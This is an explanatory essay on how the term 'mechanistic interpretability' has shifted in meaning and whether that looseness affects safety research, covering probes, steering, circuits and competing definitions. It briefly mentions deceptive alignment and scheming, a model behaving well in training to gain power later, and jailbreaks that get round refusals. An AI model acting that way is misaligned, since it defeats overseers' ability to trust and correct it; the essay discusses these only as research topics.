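# Does Loose Use of the Term "Mechanistic Interpretability" Affect AI Safety Research and Decisions?

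## What the term has meant, and what would count as a practical consequence

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the inside of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. The name dates from about 2020, and researchers now use it for several things: the attempt to work out, step by step, how a network computes its output; any study of a network's internals; the work of one particular community; and, at its loosest, all research that tries to explain AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether this looseness does harm. Judging who is right requires knowing what the research involves, how the term's meaning changed, and how loose use of a term could do harm.

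### Looking inside a network

Developers do not write a neural network's abilities by hand, but design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do. When the network processes an input, it uses the input and the weights to compute further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer reads from a shared running total and adds its result back, while components called attention heads move information from one word to another. Researchers can read and change any of these numbers, but they have no ready way to tell what the numbers represent.

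A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A successful probe suggests that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the network uses it, since probes pick up correlations. Even the first conclusion needs care, because Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, that many early probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network's representations.

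Activation patching is an intervention in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies some activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the copied activations causally affect the answer, at least for this pair of prompts.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For example, given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some attention heads pick out an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever followed it. Researchers call these induction heads.

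Single neurons often make poor building blocks for such accounts, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in an image model that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. This does not establish whether the original network relies on those features, and the causal tests that would settle it require substantial resources.

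Steering means adding a direction (a fixed pattern across many neurons) to a model's activations to change what the model does. It can work even when nobody can explain why.

### From the coinage to the broad definition

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". By his own account from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, he wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from what most people then meant by interpretability, especially saliency maps, which show which pixels of an image mattered to a network's classification. Many researchers had come to doubt that saliency maps revealed much. A senior colleague at Google Brain had told Olah that all interpretability was "bullshit", and he wanted a phrase that would get such people to take a second look. Olah used the label both to name a goal, finding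 out how a network's weights map to algorithms, and to signal that the work was serious. That signal gives other researchers a reason to adopt the label, which is one reason to ask what happens when its use spreads.

Saphra and Wiegreffe place the first public use of the term in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The opening essay, *Zoom In*, does not contain the full phrase, but its credits mention Olah's attempts, from 2018, to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". The essay illustrates the standard he had in mind. The team gave seven arguments for its claim that certain neurons in an image model detect curves. They generated images that would make the neurons fire strongly, and got curves. They checked which photographs and which synthetic drawings activated the neurons,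 and rotated images to see the neighbouring detectors take over. Then they read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights, confirmed that later neurons used the result to build shapes such as circles, and set all the weights by hand from their own understanding, which produced something close to the original neurons. They still conceded that the neurons might occasionally fire for something else.

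That is mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense: explaining a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it that produce the behaviour.

The comparison with software came later. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), also in the Circuits thread, likens a network to a large compiled program, with the weights as its machine instructions. In December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, gave what Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the first explicit definition. It defined mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's detailed computations, much as a programmer might try to turn complicated binaries back into readable source code. Elhage and colleagues hoped such work could explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. They acknowledged that the transformers they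 studied were far simpler than GPT-3, with at most two layers against its 96 and one of the two main kinds of layer left out.

Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt at reverse engineering, without specifying how far the attempt had to succeed. A paper could therefore meet the definition without having reverse-engineered very much, and much of the later drift in the term's use is consistent with it.

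For a while, the term was still defined as reverse engineering. The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* collects examples from November 2022 and January 2023, and both use this definition. The organisers of a 2024 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used it too, though they added that researchers often proceed by examining weights and activations. By then many authors applied the term to any inspection of a network's internals, whether or not the goal was reverse engineering. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this broadening may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without looking inside it. The contrast with saliency maps that prompted the term has also faded, because gradient-based attribution, the family of methods behind those maps, is again an ordinary tool of the field.

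Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from AI companies, non-profits and universities, noted the inconsistency in early 2025 and chose a technical sense for their review. They used the term for work on the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise, meaning how it solves a whole class of problems rather than why it made one particular decision. Their review still covers two different procedures. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In concept-based work, they start from an existing human concept and look for where the network represents it, often with probes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, so a reader who takes "mechanisms" to mean established causes will be wrong about some of this work.

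In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which was moving away from full reverse engineering, published a definition that doesn't mention mechanisms. The forum post on older usage quotes it in full. Under this definition, work is "mechanistic" if it concerns a model's internals (its weights and activations), and it is "interpretability" if it aims to understand or explain the model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is work that does both, "using model internals to understand or explain behavior". This broad sense of the term includes probes but excludes steering a model purely to control it, because that explains nothing.

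According to the post's author, who thinks the change is reasonable, what people used to call "mech interp" is now called "ambitious mech interp", and what is now called "mech interp" would once have been called "transparency techniques". One commenter said it seemed perverse to him to call a linear probe mechanistic when it has nothing to do with mechanisms, though he granted that he was not a practitioner and that terminology is what it is. Others have proposed stricter definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, require explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

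### Four senses, and a paper that falls between them

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort current usage into four senses:

1. The narrow technical sense covers work that explains networks through their causal mechanisms.
2. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
3. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community, a group that formed largely outside the older study of language models in computational linguistics.
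4. The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI systems, especially language models.

ROME, a 2022 method for editing a language model, uses activation patching, a causal intervention on a model's internals. There is therefore a good case that it counts as mechanistic interpretability under both technical senses, and it clearly counts under the fourth. Yet Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, excluded ROME in a popular guide he wrote that year. The same guide included activation patching, which he credited to the ROME paper. It is hard to find a technical definition that includes the technique but excludes the paper he credited with it. Nanda did not offer one; he wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

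A probe for grammar in a translation model, like those computational linguists were building in 2017, meets the broad technical sense because it describes activations. It doesn't meet the narrow technical sense, because it involves no causal claim, or the narrow cultural sense, because of who built it. Induction heads meet all four senses, but the strictest proposals, which require the whole causal path from input to output, would exclude even these.

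The two technical senses closely match the narrow and broad senses already described. The two cultural senses concern the phrase's use as the name of a field, team, workshop or grant area.

### The label, the working terms and overclaiming

Complaints about loose language in this research often run together troubles that have different causes and different cures.

The simplest problem is an ambiguous field label, which a one-sentence definition fixes. A reader who sees "mechanistic interpretability" on a team page or in a call for proposals cannot tell from the phrase alone whether to expect a causal account of a behaviour or a probe with good accuracy.

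The words researchers use for what they find are also ambiguous. "Feature" is the standard example. The glossary to *Zoom In* defines it as a scalar function of the input, in practice a single neuron or a direction among neurons. In much of the work on sparse autoencoders, it means a unit the autoencoder has learned, with the suggestion that the unit stands for one concept. In machine learning at large, it means any representation of the data, designed or learned. The meaning of "circuit" has shifted as well. Olah and colleagues meant a set of features and the weights that connect them, and they expected to read an algorithm off those weights. In later work, a circuit is often a group of components that closely reproduces the full model's performance on a narrow task, which researchers can show without having read any algorithm. A paper can therefore define mechanistic interpretability clearly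 and still leave both words unclear. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard disputes over such words as ordinary ones, which researchers usually settle by arguing in shared venues. They think the label "mechanistic interpretability" is different because it also marks who belongs to which group.

Overclaiming means stating more than the evidence supports, and people can do it without using vague words. Suppose a team trains a probe on true and false statements about geography, finds that it separates them well, and announces that the probe can tell when the model is lying. The announcement is in plain English, but it is unwarranted because a false statement about geography is not a lie and the team never tested the probe on anything else. Renaming the field would not prevent this kind of overclaiming. A paper can also use the field's label without overclaiming. Elhage and colleagues used it in their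 second paragraph and said in the same introduction that they were a very long way from fully reverse engineering large models.

If an audit finds that papers on network internals exaggerate, that is evidence of overclaiming, but it is evidence against the label "mechanistic interpretability" only if the label contributed to misleading readers.

### A test for practical consequences

For a loose term to do harm in practice, somebody has to read it, come away with a false belief, and act on the belief. Loose use therefore has a practical consequence only if three conditions hold together:

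1. A reader takes the term to promise more than the work delivers, or something other than it delivers.
2. Nothing else in the document corrects the reading.
3. A decision would otherwise have gone differently.

"Decisions" here include whether to award a grant or release a model, which literature a researcher searches, and what a student works on.

A foundation that wants causal accounts of how models reach their answers might receive a proposal for a project on probes, labelled "mechanistic interpretability". If the grant officer assumes the narrow sense of the term, the case meets the first condition. It fails the second if page two says that the project will train linear probes and measure their accuracy, and the officer knows what that involves. It fails the third if the foundation would have funded probes anyway, because the misunderstanding would not have affected the decision.

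The forum post on older usage contains a more realistic candidate. A newcomer reads an old claim that "mech interp" would allow people to detect deceptive alignment, meaning a model that behaves well in training so as to gain power later. The writer meant reverse engineering. The newcomer, who has learned the broad sense, thinks of today's probes, which take less work, and concludes that they can detect deceptive alignment, which the writer never claimed. The first condition plausibly holds. The second will often fail when the old text is a research paper, since the papers quoted in the post explain what they mean by the term, but a passing remark in a blog comment may not. There is no evidence on whether the third condition holds, because the post contains no example of a decision that went wrong this way.

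Different evidence bears on each condition. Surveys and experiments can measure what readers expect when they see the term, and anyone can read a document to check whether it corrects those expectations. The third condition is a counterfactual, and is much harder to establish than the other two. One partial check is to replace the term with "research on model internals". If a reader would still have made the same mistake, "mechanistic interpretability" did not cause it, however loosely the author used the term. But this check works only if somebody recorded the reasons for the decision. Grant-makers and companies often give their reasons briefly or not at all, and when they do, failing to find harmful cases is rather weak evidence that there were none.

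## Two research communities and the work they duplicated

The most concrete criticism of the label is that it set a new group of researchers apart from an older one already studying the same kind of network, and that the new group then repeated some of the older group's work. If researchers skipped relevant papers because those papers weren't called mechanistic, loose use of the term changed what they worked on.

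### How two groups came to study the same models

Around 2016, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, began publishing focused analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They trained probes, studied attention, looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and sometimes intervened on those neurons to check. In November 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own conference track.

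Olah's circuits work began in computer vision, where it was new. Machine learning research in 2020 still focused largely on image classification. Saphra found that over three times as many of that year's ICML papers cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. In 2021 the Circuits researchers turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the Circuits researchers' goals and methods in this area continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

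Many of the people who followed them came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning. They often came because they thought language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect the newcomers mistook NLP researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest, when many NLP researchers did not know the forum work existed. Popular guides for beginners often started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

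### What they did twice

Probing is the best-documented case. NLP researchers made it popular between 2016 and 2019 and soon found that it easily misleads. They responded with proper baselines, measures that penalise a probe for complexity, and experiments that changed the probed information to see whether the model's behaviour also changed. The newer community was at first wary of probing. In 2022, Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* listed it under "Non-MI Techniques". Within about two years, researchers close to that community were training linear probes for properties such as truth, and Nanda later told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that these probes, like sparse autoencoders, face the old objection that a correlation is not a cause. In 2024, researchers were recommending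 causal tests for autoencoder features, much as NLP researchers had done for probes from 2018.

Nanda's guide wrongly credits activation patching to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two papers from 2020, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues on gender bias and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues on how models handle entailment and negation. Geiger's paper appeared at BlackboxNLP, where a forum reader could easily have missed it. Vig's appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference of the kind the newcomers preferred, so separate venues do not fully explain the oversight. The title of Vig's paper uses the term "causal mediation analysis", which would not have helped anyone searching for "activation patching". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-wrote both Vig's paper and the ROME paper, so he at least knew the earlier work. Vig and Geiger lost some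 credit, but there is no sign in this history that anyone had to reinvent patching.

Saphra and Wiegreffe take the guide's exclusion of ROME as a sign that the boundary had become cultural, but the guide's entries can be read more charitably. Nanda describes ROME as a technique for editing a fact in a network's memory, and he counts causal tracing, the form of patching the ROME paper focused on, as mechanistic. A distinction between explaining a network and editing it would account for both choices, though he did not draw one explicitly. His treatment of probing is harder to defend. The guide's mechanistic techniques include collecting the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron, which he calls weak evidence of what the neuron detects. That method is as correlational as probing, yet he puts only probing on the "Non-MI" list. Still, the guide explains probing and links to a literature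 review, so a newcomer who relied on it could find the older work.

NLP researchers complained in public that newer work overlooked or repeated earlier research. Belinkov welcomed a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models, but said it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas announced "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that, apart from the use of an autoencoder, many claims in one post had already appeared elsewhere, and that such neglect was "not atypical". Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these remarks from social media. They don't count how many papers from the newer community repeat earlier results or estimate how much time this took, so the complaints could reflect anything from a nuisance to a serious waste.

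### Why the older community took the name

By 2024, many NLP researchers were calling their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was "mechanistic interpretability", though he did not know why. Professors who wanted students therefore had a reason to use the phrase, as did anyone applying to the charities that had put millions into such research. By using the label, researchers could also show the newer community that they wanted to join its conversation. Nanda said he was happy to see the term spread beyond effective altruism, the movement that many in the newer community and much of the money had come from.

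None of these reasons required anyone to change methods. An NLP researcher could keep running the same probes and call them mechanistic, which is roughly how the phrase came to cover all interpretability research.

The newer community also did original work. NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads that behave predictably, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads operate together. Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that the newer community backed its claims about attention with causal tests more often, and that its circuit framework inspired NLP researchers. They credit it with interpretability's new popularity. This makes the loss from duplicated work harder to judge, because a student who repeats a probing result from 2019 has wasted some effort, but might never have worked on interpretability without the excitement around the term "mechanistic interpretability."

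### Old promises and new readers

Loose use of the term can also mislead people who read old texts. A newcomer, for example, may take an early claim about "mech interp" for a claim about probes. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a 2026 forum post, warns of this and makes a parallel point about "scheming", a term whose meaning also drifted although it does not name a community. In 2023 Carlsmith used that word for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training as a route to power. A year later Apollo Research, a safety organisation, applied it to models pursuing a goal that the researchers had supplied in the prompt. An old assurance that some kind of model cannot scheme may therefore cover less than a new reader thinks.

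The commenter who objected to calling linear probes mechanistic had first asked whether people really did so. Someone replied that they did and linked to the posters from that year's ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The commenter wanted to reserve the term for the study of mechanisms by which a trained network computes something useful, and to call the wider activity "interpretability" or "transparency". Someone also urged everyone entering the field to read Saphra and Wiegreffe's history. None of the replies describes a reader who was misled by the old usage.

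The post's example of a misleading claim is hypothetical, but Nanda's guide contains a real claim that can be checked for the same problem. The guide describes "enumerative safety", the idea that researchers could come to understand every feature in a model and then look through them for undesirable behaviour such as deception. A reader who knew only the broad sense of mechanistic interpretability might take this as a prediction about probes. That mistake is hard to make, because the entry specifies every feature and calls the idea ambitious, and the guide defines the field early on as reverse engineering. Passing remarks on forums, where the newer community held much of its early discussion, remain the greater risk.

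### The word or the venues

Even if Olah had never coined the phrase, safety researchers would still have posted on forums while NLP researchers published with the ACL, and people arriving from other fields would have known little of the older literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the confusion a historical accident. In their appendix, they blame the duplicated research on the division between the communities and say that sharing the term "mechanistic" hides this division.

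Some of the complaints they collected also suggest causes other than the word itself. Michael Saxon blamed publication policies that drove young researchers away from NLP conferences by making it harder to post and publicise preprints. The ACL had such a policy until about 2024. Another critic, posting as @typedfemale, thought Anthropic should have grounded its interpretability work in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Researchers who overlook signal processing as well as NLP probably tend to miss work in distant fields generally, and a better definition of "mechanistic" would not change that.

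The best evidence that the term itself makes work hard to find comes from *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), which tried to map the field by keyword. In Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23 publications for 2024, against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The paper reports that such searches missed relevant papers that did not use the label, while the label on its own returned work from other disciplines unrelated to neural networks. A researcher who looked for earlier work this way would miss much of it. But part of the gap arose because the databases do not index blogs and forums, which is again a problem of venue.

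Several kinds of evidence could show whether the label or the separate venues kept researchers from citing earlier NLP work. A study could compare papers by the same authors at the same conferences, with and without the label, and count how often each group cites relevant NLP work from before 2021. If the labelled papers cited less of it, that would suggest the label was a barrier. Timing could also help, because many NLP researchers adopted the label while the venues were still largely separate. A rise in citations to their older papers at that point would suggest that the label had been the barrier, whereas a rise only after the groups began sharing workshops would suggest that the venues had been. Researchers could also ask authors how they searched for earlier work. Neither Saphra and Wiegreffe nor Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a comparison of this kind, so the history supports the claim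 that the division led to duplicated work much better than the claim that the label did.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also belong to the older community, and the earlier work they cite includes several of their own papers. But they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda, and they give the newcomers generous credit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe much the same clash, but they draw on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so their account is not independent. They add that the newer community defended its detailed mechanistic explanations as giving deeper insight, but they don't name anyone who made this argument.

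Two AI safety researchers have confirmed the gap between the communities, though only in brief remarks. Replying to a post that defended reframing old ideas, Stephen Casper (posting as scasper) agreed that reframing can be productive, but thought the safety community's work on superposition had created "generational confusion and insularity". Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which may explain why one neuron responds to unrelated things. Other researchers had worked on a closely related problem under the name "disentanglement", which Nanda also put on his "Non-MI" list. Casper's example is the most plausible case of vocabulary causing harm by itself, although "superposition" is a term researchers use in their work, and a clearer name for the field would not have removed it. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that his community's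 new engagement with academic conferences had not extended to the specialist NLP venues.

### Whether the split is closing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey by authors from both traditions, reports that previously scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". Its history of the field goes back well before the Circuits thread, connecting sparse autoencoders to 1996 work on sparse coding, and recent circuit-finding in language models to 1992 research that extracted simple formal machines from recurrent networks. It also covers the older criticisms of probing at length. A student who starts with this survey will learn about the earlier work that a reading list beginning in 2021 leaves out.

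Members of the two communities have also worked together. Geiger, whose 2020 paper the guide overlooked, organised the 2024 ICML workshop with Nanda, and Casper and Nanda both co-wrote the 2025 review with Sharkey and colleagues. But Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in slides from late 2024 that members of the newer community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka thought in 2025 that academics had not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic".

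The survey is weaker evidence of convergence than its author list suggests. Saphra co-wrote it, so it is not independent of her earlier history, and people who agree to write a survey together are probably less divided than their colleagues. Barez and colleagues also complain that researchers still do not use "mechanistic interpretability" clearly or consistently. If they are right about both the convergence and the inconsistent use, the two communities have been coming together without first agreeing on what the term means, and a loose label that both could use may even have made this easier.

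## The argument that one word covers claims of different strength

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability makes it difficult to judge how much a result establishes. For example, "the model encodes refusal" could mean that a researcher can predict from the activations when the model will refuse a request, that changing those activations makes the model refuse, or that the model refused on one occasion because of them. These claims need different evidence, and a reader who mistakes a weak one for a strong one will expect things of the model that nobody has tested.

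Joshi and colleagues connect the problem to the word "mechanistic". Philosophers of science had long used it for explanations of how causes produce effects, so researchers who set out to reverse engineer a network's computations implicitly promised causal knowledge. In the broad sense of mechanistic interpretability, a probe also counts as mechanistic, though it gives no causal knowledge on its own.

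### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The argument rests on a classification by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference. An association question asks whether A goes along with B. An intervention question asks whether changing A changes B. A counterfactual question asks whether, in one particular case, changing A would have changed B.

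Joshi and colleagues apply this to a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let *y* be the outcome (1 if the model refuses, 0 if it complies) and *h* a representation that researchers compute from the activations at some layer. The association claim is:

*p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*)

The claim is that the probability of refusal given *h* differs from the overall probability of refusal. If the model refuses 50% of a set of test prompts, but 95% of those on which a probe gives a high reading, the claim is true because the reading helps to predict refusal.

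For an intervention claim, researchers compare two quantities:

*p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) and *p*(*y*)

Here "do" means that a researcher sets *h* to a chosen value *h*′ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In the example, she would force a high reading on every prompt, including those the model would ordinarily answer, and count the refusals. The refusal rate might be 95% or still 50%. She can't tell which from the association alone, because a third factor could explain it. For example, an earlier layer might respond to mentions of weapons, which might raise the probe's reading and separately lead the model to refuse. In that case, forcing the reading up would not change the refusal rate.

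The counterfactual claim concerns a single prompt, *x*₀, on which the model complied:

*y*(*x*₀; *h* ← *h*′) = 1

This means that the model would have refused that prompt if *h* had been *h*′. A developer can't infer what would have happened on a particular prompt from an average effect. If an intervention raises refusals from 50 in 100 prompts to 70, it may have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals and left the rest unchanged, or it may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers.

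This last step is easier for neural networks than for most things scientists study. A doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, but a developer can run the same prompt twice and change only *h*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that networks are deterministic functions and that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that standard activation patching does not amount to a counterfactual, because it lacks a model of the background factors that must stay fixed. For a claim about particular activations on a particular prompt, it is hard to see what is missing once the developer has the weights, the prompt and the random seed. Joshi and colleagues themselves list patching on a single prompt among counterfactual methods, and they leave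 open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

Their worry applies more strongly to claims about concepts. To say that the model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful", a researcher first has to decide which activations count as recognising harm and what else in the network would have been different.

### What a developer could get wrong about refusal

A probe that accurately predicts refusal on new prompts supports a modest conclusion, which Joshi and colleagues word as "Refusal is decodable from this layer." Its accuracy does not show that the model represents refusal in that layer or that the layer computes the decision to refuse.

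Steering gives stronger evidence. Researchers pick a direction *v*, replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, and see whether refusals become more common as they increase the strength α. If they do, the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but the researchers don't yet know whether they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Another direction might work just as well, the chosen direction might mix several concepts, or the added push might exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's ordinary refusals. Rerunning an old jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's refusals, can show whether the change would have stopped it, but not whether the change would stop a new one.

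A developer who reads that a layer "encodes refusal" may want to use that finding to make her model refuse harmful requests more often. If she mistakes the probe's result for an intervention result, she will expect pushing activations along the probe's direction to produce the 95% refusal rate that goes with high readings. If the probe was tracking mentions of weapons instead, her model may refuse exactly as often as before. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniel Tan and others as a real example in which a probe is highly accurate but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

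This mistake probably does fairly little harm, because the developer is likely to discover it the first time she tries to steer the model. It would be more harmful to assume that successful steering means she has fully explained refusal. If the steering works on all her test prompts, she might conclude that she controls the mechanism and release the model with fewer other safeguards. A jailbreak that gets a harmful answer by some other route would expose the error, but perhaps only after release.

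Joshi and colleagues argue that engineers can't dismiss theories of mechanisms just because a method works, since success in one setting often doesn't carry over to another. For example, edits to a model's knowledge have failed when someone paraphrased the question, and probes have failed on unfamiliar kinds of input. They accept wider testing as a partial answer, since it would catch some of these failures, but they think causal analysis would also let researchers predict which changes are likely to cause failures. Such predictions would be valuable, but they leave it to future work to check them against failures that have not yet happened.

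### Saying what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what they are trying to measure and which explanations their evidence does not rule out, and they borrow a technical term for each.

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. A probe's estimand is how well someone can predict refusal from the activations, but the developer needs to know how much the refusal rate would change if she altered those activations. A paper can therefore estimate the probe's quantity very precisely without helping her.

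An equivalence class is a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so telling them apart takes a magnet. Similarly, if all the honest answers in a test set are formal, a researcher who finds a direction that separates them from the dishonest answers can't tell whether it tracks honesty or formality. To find out, she needs examples in which one varies without the other.

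A claim can go too far even when the evidence is of the right kind. Suppose researchers remove a set of components and the model stops performing a task. Because they intervened, they can say that these components affect the task. But if they call the set "the circuit", readers may conclude that no other circuit would explain the results equally well, which the experiment did not establish. "A circuit" would be safer, although some authors no doubt use "the circuit" just to mean the one they found.

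The word "feature" is even more ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues count four uses of it in mechanistic interpretability alone. For their own analysis, they choose a purely geometric definition, under which any subspace of a representation (any set of directions) is a feature, whether or not it means anything to a person. A reader who assumes that every feature corresponds to a concept would badly misread a paper that used this definition.

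The authors have a stake in the solution they recommend. It draws on causal representation learning, a field that studies when researchers can recover the underlying causes of their data, and one of its worked examples is a method that Joshi helped develop. But they say that interpretability researchers had already identified many of these problems, and the distinction between predicting refusal and causing it does not depend on adopting their methods.

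### A definition with four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead propose giving the term "mechanistic interpretability" a fixed meaning. They define it as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A **model-level** explanation is about the neural network itself, which takes in text and produces probabilities for the next word or word fragment. For example, it might explain why a network gives "B" a high probability after "ABABA". An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is not model-level, because it concerns the larger system built around the network. Neither is the finding that a separate filter caused a chatbot to refuse a request. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this condition reflects how the field happened to develop, and that people usually deal with whole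 systems. A developer worried about what her product does may therefore need explanations that the definition excludes.

**Ontic** means that the explanation refers to things that exist in the model. An account of which attention heads move which information qualifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude a 2023 account of "circuit efficiency", which explains a network's behaviour through a hypothesised measure of how efficient its circuits are. That account might help predict what a network will do, but it doesn't identify a part of the network that does it.

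This condition is hard to apply to features, because nobody can inspect a network and simply see which of them are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an explanation keeps making successful predictions about the activations at every layer, it would be a remarkable coincidence if its features didn't exist. They also adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activations represents a property:

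1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at its task.
3. A researcher can make the model mistake an input for one with the property by patching in activations from elsewhere.

On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, a successful probe passes only the first test. Researchers would also have to intervene on the model to show that it represents refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use philosophy to draw much the same distinction that Joshi and colleagues draw from statistics.

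**Causal-mechanistic** means that the explanation traces a continuous chain of causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a metal rod that expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. "All metals expand when heated" doesn't qualify, because it cites a general law and leaves out the process. A correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks doesn't qualify either, since hot weather may cause both. Within interpretability, this condition excludes concept-based work, including a probe with no supporting intervention.

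**Falsifiable** means that the explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). If a researcher claims that certain attention heads let a model continue repeated patterns, she can predict that disabling them will damage that ability, and test the prediction. If she adds "unless something else takes over" and names the something else only after a test fails, no result can count against the claim.

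Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect some non-mechanistic work to be useful, and they do not mean their definition as a ranking. They ask only that researchers not call such work mechanistic. Their definition would, however, exclude a good deal of work that is now called mechanistic interpretability.

### How complete must the causal chain be?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a causal-mechanistic explanation covers the process from end to end, "without any unexplained gaps". Read literally, this requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output, which is much stricter than requiring only that the explanation be causal.

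The end-to-end requirement is so strict that the standard account of induction heads would not count as mechanistic interpretability. Induction heads are the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern such as "ABABA". In the standard account, heads in an earlier layer mark each letter with the one before it, and induction heads in a later layer use these marks to find the letter that followed the earlier "A". Researchers have supported this account with causal tests, and it is one of the field's central results. But in a large language model, other components also process the text and affect the final probability of "B", and the account leaves out much of what they do.

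Researchers could follow the path from input to output much more completely in the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021. The same discovery might therefore count as mechanistic in a toy model but not in a larger one. A definition with that result would be a poor guide to the field, because the claim about what the heads do is much the same in both cases.

Requiring explanations to be complete would also let in unhelpful ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that for any network and any input, someone can record every calculation the network performs. The record has no gaps and proves that the input leads to the output, but they say it is not usually a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A completeness requirement would thus exclude induction heads and accept billions of lines of arithmetic, unless the definition also required that people be able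 to learn something from the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi probably don't intend the literal reading. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that the right level of detail depends on the interpreter's goal, and they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Their example of a faithful explanation is an account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic, and they say that some other explanations in the field match the models they describe less closely, layer by layer. If a coarse but continuous chain is enough, induction heads can count as mechanistic after all. But unless researchers agree on how coarse the chain may be, two groups could apply the same definition and disagree about which papers qualify.

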